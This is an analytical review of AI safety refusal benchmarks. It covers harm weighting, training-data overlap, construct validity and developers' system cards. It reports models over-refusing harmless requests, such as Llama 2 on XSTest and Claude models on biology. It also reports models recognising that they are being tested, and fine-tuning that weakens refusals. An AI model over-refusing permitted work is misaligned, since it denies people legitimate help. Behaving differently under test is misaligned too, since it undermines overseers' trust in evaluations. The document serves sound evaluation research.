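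Yu and colleagues also discuss a more fundamental objection, which they attribute to Dobbe, that AI failures come from complicated interactions between people, organisations and software, so multiplying the failure rates of separate parts is the wrong method. They reply that nuclear power and aviation have the same difficulty, and that engineers in those fields still use such estimates, alongside other methods, to compare orders of magnitude and find the largest contributors to risk.

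The reply is convincing for common harms like fraud, where companies could count attempts and losses. It is weaker for deliberate catastrophes, because attackers choose whatever route the safeguards cover least and there is hardly any record to check the estimates against. Refusing to estimate doesn't avoid the problem, because a benchmark with equal weights still treats a weapons item as no more important than a defamation item, which very few people would defend explicitly.

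### Separate scores and minimums

Benchmark makers can avoid choosing weights by publishing a result for each category and no total. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests whether models give people advice they can use in their circumstances, comes close to this. It combines four qualities into an overall score with stated weights, but reports harm separately so that a fluent answer can't make up for unsafe advice. Among the more capable of its 15 models, capability varied by more than a full point while average harm stayed between 2.6 and 3.1, so a high overall score would have been a poor guide to harm.

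Separate results for each category suit specialists, such as a bank concerned with fraud or a government concerned with weapons, because they can apply their own weights. The results are less useful to a buyer who has to choose one product and doesn't know how to compare 12 numbers. The categories can also overlap. Ghosh and colleagues point out that a request about defamation can produce an answer that helps with a crime, which AILuminate would still count under defamation.

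A minimum standard for each category gives buyers a simple answer without letting good results in one category make up for bad results in another. MLCommons used a form of this in version 0.5 of its benchmark in 2024, when Vidgen and colleagues graded each of the seven categories and took the lowest as the overall grade, to reduce the risk of overstating a model's safety. The rule also made the number of items per category much less important. Weapons of mass destruction had 2,290 of the 43,090 items, while hate had 27,250, mostly because the researchers inserted the names of many groups into the same templates. In a simple average of all items, failing every weapons item would have lowered the score only as much as failing 8.4% of the hate items.

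AILuminate 1.0 grades each hazard separately, but its overall grade goes back to pooling unsafe answers across all 12 categories. An overall grade of "Excellent" allows at most 0.1% unsafe answers, or 12 out of 12,000. If all 12 were about weapons of mass destruction, the model would still be graded "Excellent" overall, despite a 1.2% failure rate in that category.

A minimum rule that sets the same standard for every hazard treats failing on defamation as being as bad as failing on weapons. Vidgen and colleagues thought that thresholds would probably have to differ between hazards. In version 0.5 they did differ, because most grades depended on a comparison with a reference model, which gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the weapons items and 3.0% of those about sex-related crimes. A model that gave unsafe answers to 1.3% of the items in each category would therefore be "high risk" for weapons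 and "moderate-low risk" for sex-related crimes. The stricter standard for weapons seems sensible, but it resulted from the reference model giving fewer unsafe answers to those items, not from the severity of the harm.

The lowest of several scores is also especially sensitive to chance and to grading errors. A model with a true refusal rate of 90% in every category would have about a one in six chance of failing at least four of HarmBench's 22 general items, which would bring its lowest score down to 82% or less. In version 0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark, a "high risk" grade for weapons required only about 27 unsafe answers. People who checked a sample of the judge model's "unsafe" flags, across all categories, agreed with only 54% of them.

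The best approach is probably to set a strict limit for each of the few categories where one successful request could be catastrophic, and use a weighted total for the rest, with the weights published so that others can change them. Checking a strict limit takes many items. If a model refuses all 56 chemical and biological items in HarmBench, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence. With 1,000 items, the upper limit would be about 0.3%, and showing a failure rate below 0.1% would take roughly 3,000 distinct items. At the price of WMDP's expert-written questions, those 3,000 items would cost about $150,000, which a large AI company could afford but most academic groups that write benchmarks could not.

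## How the choice of examples shapes what models learn to refuse

A harm that a benchmark leaves out can also be missing from a model's safety training. Developers often teach refusal through fine-tuning, which is extra training on a smaller set of examples after a model has learned from general text. They adopt a harm taxonomy, write or generate requests for each category, and pair each request with a refusal for the model to learn. Some developers use reinforcement learning, in which a rule or another model scores the answers and rewards refusals of harmful requests. Developers then test the model on a benchmark that may well have the same categories and similar requests.

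A benchmark can influence this process in three ways:

- Its requests, or close copies of them, end up in the training data.
- Developers build their own training requests around its categories.
- Developers try several training methods and keep the one that scores best on it.

### Overlapping requests

Researchers sometimes train on benchmark requests deliberately. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) uses 1,844 harmful training requests from AdvBench, SALAD-Bench and two other lists, after removing any that might appear in its tests. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) trains models on 80 HarmBench requests and tests them on 296 others. This avoids testing a model on requests it has already seen, but the same people wrote both sets to the same criteria, so a good result on the 296 test requests is weaker evidence than a good result on someone else's list.

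Accidental overlap is harder to detect. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) compared the 464,092 training examples for their small Russian and English moderation filter with the benchmarks they had tested it on. At least 27.1% of a Russian set of prompt injections (messages that try to override an application's instructions) overlapped with the training data, as did 21.3% of the requests in Aegis 2.0, a public English benchmark. The filter caught 99.9% of the Russian attacks, but Oblakov and colleagues rightly warn against treating this as independent evidence of how it would handle new ones.

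The overlap made little difference to most scores. The largest change from removing the affected items was on a set of jailbreaks, where the share of attacks caught fell from 80.6% to 78.4%. However, the search for overlap could not detect translated copies, and removing copies does not undo the effect of training on very similar requests.

Young (2025) found much larger drops on new material in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, which tested ten filters on public prompts and on 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, fell from 91.0% correct on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, while another filter lost only 6.5 percentage points. Young suspects contamination, but most of the new prompts used disguises such as a professional setting, so they may simply have been harder.

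*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even starker case, in which a filter scored perfectly on a test that overlapped with public data but caught none of the harmful requests in JailbreakBench. Those requests are written plainly, with no manipulation, so the filter may have learned to recognise attack techniques rather than harmful subjects. Neither result shows how much of the drop came from memorising test items.

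### Shared categories

A developer can leave a benchmark's requests out of the training data and still adopt its categories of harm. Oblakov and colleagues matched 14 categories of a filter's training data to those of MLCommons and Aegis. Cybercrime has 7,621 examples, weapons 1,916 and Nazi propaganda 31. These numbers probably reflect what data was available more than how dangerous each harm is. However, the categories had a limited effect on the filter because the labelled examples make up only 18.2% of its unsafe training data.

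The link is closer in *FalseReject*, by Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), a set of requests that look harmful but are not. It takes its 44 categories from SORRY-Bench. Zhang and colleagues generated about 15,000 training requests, balanced them across the categories, and tested the trained models on SORRY-Bench and other benchmarks. Reusing the categories is legitimate because the training requests are harmless and the test requests are harmful. But if SORRY-Bench omits a harm, the training set and the test are both likely to omit it.

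The judge model can also share the taxonomy. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes how Meta trained one version of Llama Guard, a widely used judge, to classify content by MLCommons' hazards. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) point out that its election category covers only false information about how elections work. Targeted political manipulation falls outside it. If a developer trains on these categories and uses this judge, the training data could omit political manipulation, and the judge might not flag responses that help with it.

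### Choosing methods by their scores

Benchmarks can influence training even if the training data shares none of their requests or categories. Suppose a developer tries 20 training methods, each producing a model with a true refusal rate of 90%, and tests every model on 200 requests. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 94% by luck. The developer keeps that method and reports an improvement that would disappear on new requests.

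Methods differ in which requests they handle well, so choosing among them by benchmark results favours those that work on the benchmark's type of request. A developer who tests only on overt requests has no reason to prefer a method that also handles subtle ones.

Oblakov and colleagues guarded against this. Three of their test sets had influenced which versions of the filter they kept, so they reserved a fourth and used it once, after the filter was final. The filter wrongly flagged 40 of the 71 safe answers in the fourth set (56%), compared with 4% and 19% in two of the earlier sets. The fourth set's answers were role-play replies, which are unusual, so selection probably doesn't fully explain the gap. Still, without that set, the developers would have judged their filter much more favorably.

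*HARC* (2026) proposes a new way of training models to refuse and compares it with ordinary fine-tuning on the same training data, so a difference between the two methods can't come from one having better examples.

### What leading developers disclose

All of this evidence comes from academic experiments and small filters. Leading AI companies keep most of their training data secret, so the claim that public benchmarks shape what their models refuse is an inference. The inference is plausible because the companies' researchers can read the same papers and download the same lists. But the companies also have usage records and in-house specialists, and outsiders can't tell how much of the training data comes from each source.

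A higher refusal rate doesn't show that the model has learned anything. When Marshall and colleagues first tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on biology requests in 2026, none of its refusals came from Google's interface to the model. In July almost all of them did, which suggests that Google had added or tightened a separate filter. The improvement was real for users, but it probably didn't come from a change in what the model had learned to refuse.

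### Learning the wording instead of the harm

Training data made up of requests and refusals contains no explanation of what makes a request harmful. A model can do well in training by using anything that separates the refused requests from the others, such as an alarming word, a topic or a turn of phrase. Golchin and Wetter found overt cues throughout AdvBench and HarmBench, and such cues would be easy to learn from similar training data.

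*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of whether models refuse harmless questions that sound harmful. It has 250 harmless questions that share vocabulary with harmful ones, and 200 harmful questions for contrast. The harmless questions include figures of speech, definitions, historical events and violence in games. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 21.6%. It fully refused 24 of the 25 questions about dangerous-sounding acts in obviously safe settings. It also refused every harmful question at least in part, so a benchmark with only harmful requests would have made it look almost perfect.

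Röttger and colleagues attribute the false refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning that the model reacts too strongly to certain words. They suspected that words such as "killing" had appeared mostly in unsafe requests during safety training, but they could not check because Meta had not published the data. The standing instructions that Meta supplied with the model also contributed. When the researchers removed them, full refusals of harmless questions fell from 38% to 14%.

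Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested the training explanation more directly. They fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 that had almost no safeguards, using this objective:

total loss = α × (loss on harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless requests)

The loss measures how far the model is from giving the desired answer, which is a refusal for a harmful request and help for a harmless one. Only the harmful requests count when α = 1, while the harmless ones get most of the weight when α = 0.2.

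The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful training requests to remove the harmful purpose but keep the harmless details and phrasing. They call the rewritten requests refusal triggers. The model refused 3.6% of them before training and all of them after training with α = 1.

That result alone is weak evidence, because a model trained only on refusals may learn to refuse everything. The results at α = 0.2 are more informative. The model refused 71.4% of the triggers but only 45.4% of loose rewrites that dropped more of the original details. Refusals became less common as the requests differed more from the training examples, as one would expect if the model had learned to associate refusal with the harmless parts of those examples.

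Xue and colleagues also tried a remedy, which was to pair the triggers with helpful answers and use them as the harmless training examples. They compared these 248 examples with about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca, a public training set:

| Share of requests | Before training | Trained with Alpaca | Trained with triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat requests refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
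| School mathematics problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| JailbreakBench harmless requests refused | 10.0% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| SORRY-Bench harmful requests answered | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| HEx-PHI harmful requests answered | 84.6% | 0% | 2.1% |

A developer who looked only at the two harmful-request benchmarks would choose the Alpaca version, even though it refuses nearly every mathematics problem. A small number of harmless examples that resembled the harmful ones did much more to prevent these refusals than thousands of unrelated examples.

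The experiment is an extreme case, since no company would release a model that refused 96% of school mathematics questions. Xue and colleagues also detected refusals by searching for keywords, a rough method. Their explanation of the problem is more convincing than their claim to have solved it. They write that their remedy reduces over-refusal to below its level before training, but for this model over-refusal stayed above that level on every test.

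### The cost to harmless requests

Over-refusal is the most measurable problem caused by teaching refusal badly, and researchers have had to keep making the tests for it harder. By 2024, a newer Llama model could answer nearly all of XSTest's harmless questions. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) used language models to build a larger and harder test. A model with few safeguards wrote harmful requests in ten categories, then rewrote each as five versions meant to be harmless but likely to provoke a refusal. Three other models voted on whether each version was safe, and 80,000 passed.

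Cui and colleagues tested 32 models. On the full set, an early version of GPT-3.5 refused 49% and Claude 2.1 refused 73%. Newer models usually refused less, but models that refused more harmful requests still tended to refuse more harmless ones. Many defences against jailbreaks also raised over-refusal considerably.

Cui and colleagues estimate that up to about 1.8% of the requests the automated check approved could still be harmful, or 1,440 out of 80,000. Any harmful requests left in the full set would be especially likely to end up in the benchmark's hard subset of about 1,000, because Cui and colleagues filled it with requests that at least three leading models had refused.

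Tests of over-refusal, like tests of refusal, can become training targets. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* uses 1,000 requests from the hard subset to train models not to refuse harmless questions. If some of those requests are in fact harmful, this training teaches the model to answer them.

*FalseReject* includes a test set of about 1,100 human-checked requests. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fully answered fewer than half of them, while DeepSeek-R1 fully answered 87.5%. These figures overstate how often models refuse harmless requests in everyday use, because Zhang and colleagues kept only requests that at least one model had refused.

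Training on *FalseReject* helped most on its own test. Adding its examples to the general training data for Llama 3 8B raised the share of acceptable answers from 57.4% to 98.8% on the *FalseReject* test and from 44.6% to 64.7% on OR-Bench's hard subset. The scoring counts a cautious partial answer as a success for both harmful and harmless requests, so a model that gave only such answers would score 100% on both. This favors models trained on *FalseReject*, because its examples teach them to give cautious answers that distinguish safe uses from unsafe ones.

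More recent results for biology suggest that over-refusal is now concentrated in a few cautious models. Most models answered nearly all of BioTIER's harmless requests, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 only 78.7%. Sonnet 4.6 also refused dangerous requests most often. The two models' mistaken refusals were concentrated in subjects close to dangerous ones, so a virologist would notice the problem far more than a typical biology student would.

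Claude models were also more likely than other developers' models to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones. Training may have taught them to treat certain subjects as dangerous regardless of what the user wants to know, but Anthropic may also have chosen to be strict about those subjects.

### Higher scores without better judgement

The most worrying possibility is that changing the mix of training examples could raise benchmark scores without making a model any better at refusing unfamiliar, more dangerous requests. Several experiments show that the mix affects what models learn to refuse, but none of them tests exactly this.

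In *Accidental Misalignment* (2025), Pandey, Simko and colleagues found that some fine-tuning datasets weakened a model's refusals. They fine-tuned separate copies of Llama 3.1 8B on six datasets and attacked each copy with three methods from HarmBench. Attacks on the original model succeeded 18.8% of the time on average. Training on two datasets of harmful requests with compliant answers raised this to 42.5% and 61.7%, while scores on a general-knowledge test fell by only about two points. Training on legal or cybersecurity texts raised it to 21.7%, but this is weak evidence of harm from ordinary data, because the reported percentages fit a test of 80 requests, and the increase would be only two or three requests per attack.

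López-Ávila and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to refuse about 40,000 harmful political requests, such as those for propaganda, without any examples of other harms. The share of unsafe answers across HarmBench, StrongREJECT and a third general benchmark fell from 26.3% to 0.1%. But the model also refused 74% of XSTest's harmless questions, up from 2% before the fine-tuning.

A developer who reported only the first result could claim an almost perfectly safe model, although the training data contained nothing about weapons, hacking or fraud. The XSTest result suggests that the model mostly learned to refuse anything that sounded suspicious, so the first result is weak evidence of generalisation. López-Ávila and colleagues call this version a "blunt refusal machine". They did not test whether it also refused subtle requests from specialists, so their experiment doesn't show the worrying case,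 in which a model answers such requests.

In a related experiment, adding harmless training requests that closely resembled the harmful ones reduced refusals of similar harmless requests outside the training data from 32.9% to 4.2%. Refusals of their harmful counterparts fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%. As in Xue and colleagues' experiment, the harmless examples seem to matter as much as the harmful ones.

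Most models missed one dangerous theme in BioTIER. Their developers may have trained on similar examples that all lacked this subject, or they may have considered the subject and decided to allow it. Outsiders can't tell which, because the training data is private.

There is also evidence that refusal extends beyond the trained categories without becoming indiscriminate. Oblakov and colleagues' filter had no dedicated training category for copyright or military conflict, yet it scored 0.885 and 0.875 out of 1 on requests about them, compared with at least 0.90 for most of its results. It wrongly flagged about 13–15% of the harmless requests on these subjects. This evidence is only modest because some of the filter's unlabelled training data may have covered them.

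The biology results are stronger evidence against the idea that models only learn stock examples, because the best models refused nearly all of the dangerous requests in BioTIER, where alarming words don't reliably mark a request as dangerous. Stricter safeguards evidently don't have to block many more harmless requests. When Gemini 3.1 Pro began refusing far more of the dangerous requests in July, the share of harmless requests it answered changed by no more than about two percentage points. However, BioTIER's harmless requests are generally shorter and more conceptual than its dangerous ones, so a model could tell some of them apart by style.

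A direct test of distortion would train two copies of the same model on equal numbers of refusal examples, one on stock examples and the other on requests that specialists had written about less familiar but more dangerous harms. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) takes this approach with models that process images, changing only the training data. Researchers would then test both copies on AdvBench, on XSTest and on a private set of dangerous requests written by different specialists. If the first copy did better on AdvBench but no better than the untrained model on the private set, the stock examples would have improved the score without improving protection where it matters most. Computing power should not be a serious obstacle, since López-Ávila and colleagues trained each of their models on a single graphics processor, but the specialists' time would probably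 cost far more.

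## What a published safety score shows

A model that has learned to refuse the stock examples will score high, and most buyers, regulators and journalists will see the published score without the requests behind it. If they read the score as the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, they assume that there is a single such tendency and that the benchmark measures it. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for whether a test measures what its makers say it measures. Two research groups examined this question in 2026, and their results give some reason to doubt both assumptions.

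### Scores near the ceiling

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues audited HELM Safety, the Stanford leaderboard that averages five older benchmarks. Four of the five contain requests that a model should refuse. On three of these (SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and the harmful part of XSTest), the average pass rate across 81 models was between 92% and 94%. Almost every model passed almost every item, so these benchmarks no longer separate the models, a condition called saturation. On the fourth, HarmBench, the average was 67%.

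Whether a benchmark is saturated depends on the models tested and the definition of saturation. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected results for 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks. They called a benchmark saturated if the best model led the median model by less than 5% of the possible score range. By this definition, SALAD-Bench was saturated, but the harmful part of XSTest was not. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that a saturated benchmark can still expose a weak model.

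Because of saturation, most of the differences in how models score on harmful requests in HELM Safety come from HarmBench. The overall score also includes BBQ, a test of social bias. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy ranks models more like a reasoning test than like other bias tests. A typical question describes an ambiguous situation in which the right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model can get it wrong through prejudice or poor reasoning. Better reasoning alone therefore probably raises a model's overall HELM Safety score somewhat.

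### Whether HarmBench measures one thing

Stewart and colleagues then asked whether a single tendency to refuse could explain the HarmBench results. They used item response theory, a method that exam boards use to separate the ability of students from the difficulty of questions. In its basic form, the chance that a model passes an item is:

chance of passing = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's tendency to refuse, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item distinguishes between models. If a = 1, the chance of refusal is 50% when θ equals b and 88% when θ is two units higher than b.

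The researchers hid a fifth of the results, fitted the formula to the rest and used it to predict the hidden ones. In one version, each model had a single θ for the whole benchmark. In another, each model had separate θ values for the standard items, the contextual items (which come with a document) and the copyright items. If HarmBench measured one tendency, the extra values should have made little difference to the predictions.

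The three-factor version predicted results clearly better than the best single-factor version. Stewart and colleagues scored the predictions by log-loss, which is 0 for perfect foresight and 0.693 for treating every result as a coin toss. The three-factor version scored 0.258 and the best single-factor version scored 0.322, which means they gave the actual result a typical probability of roughly 77% and 72%, respectively. The three-factor version also did better in all five random divisions of the data.

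Copyright items differ most from the rest. Models' tendencies on standard and contextual items had a correlation of 0.785, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall together perfectly. Tendencies on copyright items had a correlation of only 0.451 with those on standard items and 0.603 with those on contextual ones, probably because copyright results depend mostly on what a model has memorised, not on whether it recognises a harmful request.

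After Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items, two factors still predicted slightly better than one. The log-loss was 0.278 with two factors and 0.293 with one, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 76% and 75% for the actual outcome. Two factors did better in all five divisions. The gap might shrink further against a better single-factor formula, because this comparison used only a basic one, which had predicted much worse than two other single-factor versions on the full benchmark. Stewart and colleagues say the result does not establish two distinct attributes.

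A version with seven factors, one for each of HarmBench's harm categories, had a log-loss of 0.255, hardly better than the three-factor version. Apart from copyright, most correlations between categories were about 0.65 to 0.85, so a model that refused the cybercrime items usually refused the chemical and biological items too. This is some evidence against the worry that a benchmark's choice of harms determines which models look safe.

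I would not conclude much from it, however, because the pool mixes strict models with very permissive ones. Proprietary models passed 78% of items on average and openly downloadable ones 51%, and a gap that wide will make any two categories look related. Failures among the strictest models can be much more specific, as the single neglected theme in BioTIER showed.

In a second test, Stewart and colleagues compared developers. If a benchmark measures one tendency, two models with the same tendency should be equally likely to pass any given item, whoever built them. The researchers matched 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on their overall tendency to refuse. On 13 of the 398 items, one company's models still did better than the other's by more than chance would explain. When the researchers matched the models separately on standard, contextual and copyright items, only one such item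 remained.

This suggests that most of the apparent differences between the developers arose because the single score mixes different kinds of item. The companies' models may still behave differently, because matching models on a narrow group of items can hide a real difference within that group. When the researchers matched by harm category instead, two cybercrime items still favoured one company.

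Stewart and colleagues note other limits of the audit. Models from the same developer share training methods, so the 81 models are not independent cases. Two judge models graded the answers, and an answer passed only if both gave it the top mark. The researchers did not repeat the analysis with HarmBench's original scoring method, which could give a different pattern. The newest models in the pool are from November 2025, so the results describe the benchmark better than current products.

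### Whether refusal benchmarks agree

If several benchmarks measure the same tendency to refuse, they should rank models in roughly the same order. Desai and colleagues checked this by comparing the 48 benchmarks left after removing eight with unreliable rankings. They used rank correlations, which run from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order).

Models' scores on one knowledge or reasoning benchmark mostly agreed with their scores on others of the same kind, but the correlation between two refusal benchmarks was often close to zero or negative. A buyer could therefore choose a different model depending on which refusal benchmark they consulted.

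The benchmarks could disagree for several reasons, and the study can't establish which is right. Refusal may have several parts, so a benchmark of plain requests and one of disguised requests could both be accurate and still disagree. Chance is another likely reason, since a few items can change the order of models that all score close to the maximum.

Answers to individual items suggest that refusal benchmarks have something in common, even though their rankings differ. Desai and colleagues tested whether one tendency per model could predict its results on two benchmarks as well as a separate tendency for each. They measured accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When both benchmarks tested refusal, using separate tendencies improved accuracy by 0.021 on average, not much more than the 0.012 when both tested capability.

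A score with low agreement can still be useful. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which combines five signs of a newborn's condition that need not rise and fall together. A safety score could likewise be a checklist of separate failures. But a checklist's value depends on which items it includes and how it weights them, so defending a safety score as a checklist requires justifying its choice of harms. HarmBench, for example, gives a quarter of its weight to copyright.

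The clearest relationship in the safety data is that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Scores on the two kinds of test, where higher is better on both, had an average correlation of −0.42. The correlation was −0.51 for models released before October 2024 and −0.30 for later ones, so the trade-off may be weakening, though each group had fewer than 30 models.

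Desai and colleagues also compared tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and report that a shared scoring format predicts agreement between benchmarks better than a shared concept does. When they grouped the benchmarks only by whether a judge model graded them, format had a strong effect and concept had none in the expected direction.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because all the judge-graded benchmarks in that comparison were refusal benchmarks, and only one refusal benchmark used another format. The statistics can therefore hardly separate the effect of a benchmark's format from the effect of the concept it measures. The one exception was a multiple-choice test from a collection called SG-Bench. Its rankings resembled those of other multiple-choice tests more than those of the refusal benchmarks, so picking the safe option from a list is evidently a different skill from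 declining a request.

A benchmark's format can make refusals look like ignorance. WMDP is meant to measure dangerous knowledge, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 questions that Desai and colleagues gave it. The scoring counted each refusal as a wrong answer, so a reader who saw only the score could conclude that the model knew little about weapons.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues found that models' rankings on many safety benchmarks closely followed their general capability, so a developer could present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety. Desai and colleagues found a similar pattern for some benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour. Refusal benchmarks have a different problem, since even a weak model can score well by refusing many requests.

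### What developers publish now

Leading developers rarely use the public refusal benchmarks in their announcements. Desai and colleagues checked 11 model releases from April 2025 to March 2026 for the 56 benchmarks in their study. They found general-knowledge tests, BBQ and, in one case, WMDP, but no refusal benchmarks. The companies instead report their own tests in system cards, the long documents they publish with new models.

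Most of the results on harmful requests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) come from a private set called Production Benchmarks. OpenAI modelled it on difficult conversations from actual use because its older tests had become saturated. The set is more realistic than a list like AdvBench, but it is not a representative sample of misuse, because OpenAI chose cases that its existing models handled badly. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not reflect ordinary traffic.

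OpenAI's main measure is the safe completion rate, the share of cases in which neither the model's answer nor its actions break the company's policies. This differs from a refusal rate because a model can also pass by giving harmless partial help. In the earlier card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI used a measure that covered only what the model wrote. The company says readers should generally not compare scores from different cards, because policies, graders and test sets all change.

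Choosing cases that earlier models failed can exaggerate progress. Suppose two models each fail 5% of 10,000 conversations, and their failures are unrelated. If a developer builds a test from the older model's 500 failures, the older model will pass none of them and the newer one will pass about 475, or 95%, even though the two models are equally safe. Real models' failures overlap more than this, so the effect is smaller in practice.

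OpenAI acknowledges the effect in its jailbreak tests, which use attacks that automated systems developed against past GPT models. It says the lower scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 are therefore expected. As a partial check on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took half of the attacks from a system it had not used to produce training data. This makes it less likely that the model had merely learned to recognise one attacker's style, but the comparison with older models is still unfair.

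OpenAI's card also covers cases that lists of single requests miss. Some of its tests on self-harm and violence use conversations whose danger is apparent only when the messages are read together. Others examine the actions of AI agents, or conversations with teenagers about subjects such as eating disorders and emotional reliance. These cases are closer to the harms in incident databases than anything in HarmBench.

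Anthropic describes its standard tests more broadly, as covering its usage policy, users' wellbeing, and bias and integrity. Its cards include some unfavourable results. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, though it rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects. In the card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, it reported that the models had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm.

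Anthropic largely dealt with the second problem by changing claude.ai's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. That helps people who use the website, but other companies that build products on the model write their own instructions, so their customers may not get the same protection. A score for the model alone can therefore differ from a score for the website, even when both are correct.

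SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how versions of the model with different safeguards responded to requests for help with evading biological screening. An early version without OpenAI's separate biology filters rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. Versions with the full set of safeguards had refused throughout.

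A member of the public would therefore have been protected from the start, but only by the filters. The perfect second result is weaker evidence than the bad first one, since OpenAI knew by then what kind of request had exposed the problem. The episode still supports outside testing by specialists, because before the model's release they found a gap that an average across many harms could easily have hidden.

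Published results differ in what an outsider can check and in how much they take account of damage:

| Result | Who can see the requests | What readers get | Severity or uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety | Anyone | A score for each benchmark and an average | Not in the score |
| AILuminate | Half are confidential | A grade for each hazard and overall | Not in the grade |
| OpenAI's Production Benchmarks | OpenAI | A safe completion rate for each category | Not in the rate |
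| OpenAI's multi-message jailbreak tests | OpenAI | Success rates as the number of attacks rises | Grading considers whether an answer could meaningfully help |

Developers assess severity and uplift separately from their general refusal results. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has sections on what the models can do in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and others on safeguards and threat modelling. A specialist can read these together, but the card gives no single figure for how much damage the model's remaining failures could do. Perhaps it shouldn't, given how uncertain such a figure would be.

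Safety and capability results may also come from different settings. In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI explained that it runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, because that covers the vast majority of use, and capability tests at the highest. Each choice makes sense for its purpose, but a determined attacker would presumably use the highest setting, where the model has the reported capability but may not refuse at the reported rate.

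Another problem is that models increasingly recognise tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. He expects evaluations to become more misleading over time. The finding doesn't show that the model refuses more often when it recognises a test. Still, stock requests with overt cues are presumably among the easiest tests to recognise, which is another reason to prefer requests that look like ordinary use.

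### What "99% refused" leaves open

If a developer announces that its new model refused 99% of harmful requests, a reader can infer that the model has working safeguards against the kind of request tested, at least in the setup the developer used. Several very different models could get the same score.

A safety score is a more precise estimate when the benchmark contains more requests. If a model refuses 99 of 100 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its true failure rate on similar requests is about 0.2% to 5.4%. If it refuses 9,900 of 10,000 distinct requests, the interval is about 0.8% to 1.2%.

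When scores are near 99%, small grading errors matter. A model that refused every request would score 99% if the judge model misclassified 1% of its refusals as help. A model that helped with 2% of the requests would get the same score if the judge missed half of its harmful answers. To tell these models apart, somebody has to read the answers the judge flagged and a sample of those it didn't.

The reader also needs to know which requests the model answered, since the failures could be spread across the list or all concern biological weapons. Results by category would show which is the case, but they would not reveal a gap as narrow as the one in BioTIER.

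Even a good score in every category may apply only to people who ask openly and once. OpenAI measures the effect of persistence in its multi-message jailbreak tests, which the model passes only if it resists every attack in a series. This standard is much harder to meet than a high average refusal rate, and it is more relevant to catastrophic harms.

Finally, a better refusal rate can go with more danger if the answers have improved. Here is an invented comparison of two models that each receive 100,000 harmful requests:

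| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 98% | 99% |
| Requests answered | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of answers good enough to help | 5% | 30% |
| Useful harmful answers | 100 | 300 |

The newer model answers half as many requests but gives three times as much useful help. This matters for current models because their capabilities are rising quickly. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning it can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. If such a model answers a harmful hacking request, it could do much more harm than a model from 2024, but both would lose one point on a benchmark.

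A more informative announcement would give the number of distinct requests, who wrote them, whether the filters were on, the failures in each category and the over-refusal rate. For the most dangerous categories, it would also report how many of the harmful answers a specialist judged usable. Checking those answers would take fairly little work, because a model that refuses 99% of 3,000 requests answers only 30.

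### Why developers keep private tests and old ones

Developers have good reasons to rely on private tests. Models may train on public requests, and a test based on real conversations would be hard to publish without exposing users. A private test can also follow the company's own policies and change as new kinds of misuse appear. OpenAI, for example, could replace its saturated tests with harder ones as soon as it had enough difficult cases.

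A company could choose tests that its model passes. The cards don't suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic do this systematically, since OpenAI built a test around its models' failures and Anthropic reported that a new model had become worse. But outsiders can't tell which harms the companies left out. A private test built from past conversations will also tend to miss harms that the company's monitoring didn't detect.

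Old benchmarks are still useful for catching regressions, where a new model does worse than the last one. Saturation is almost an advantage here. If every recent model has refused 99% of a list and the next one refuses 90%, something has gone wrong, and the developer can find the cause before releasing the model. This warning is valuable even if the items don't closely resemble real misuse.

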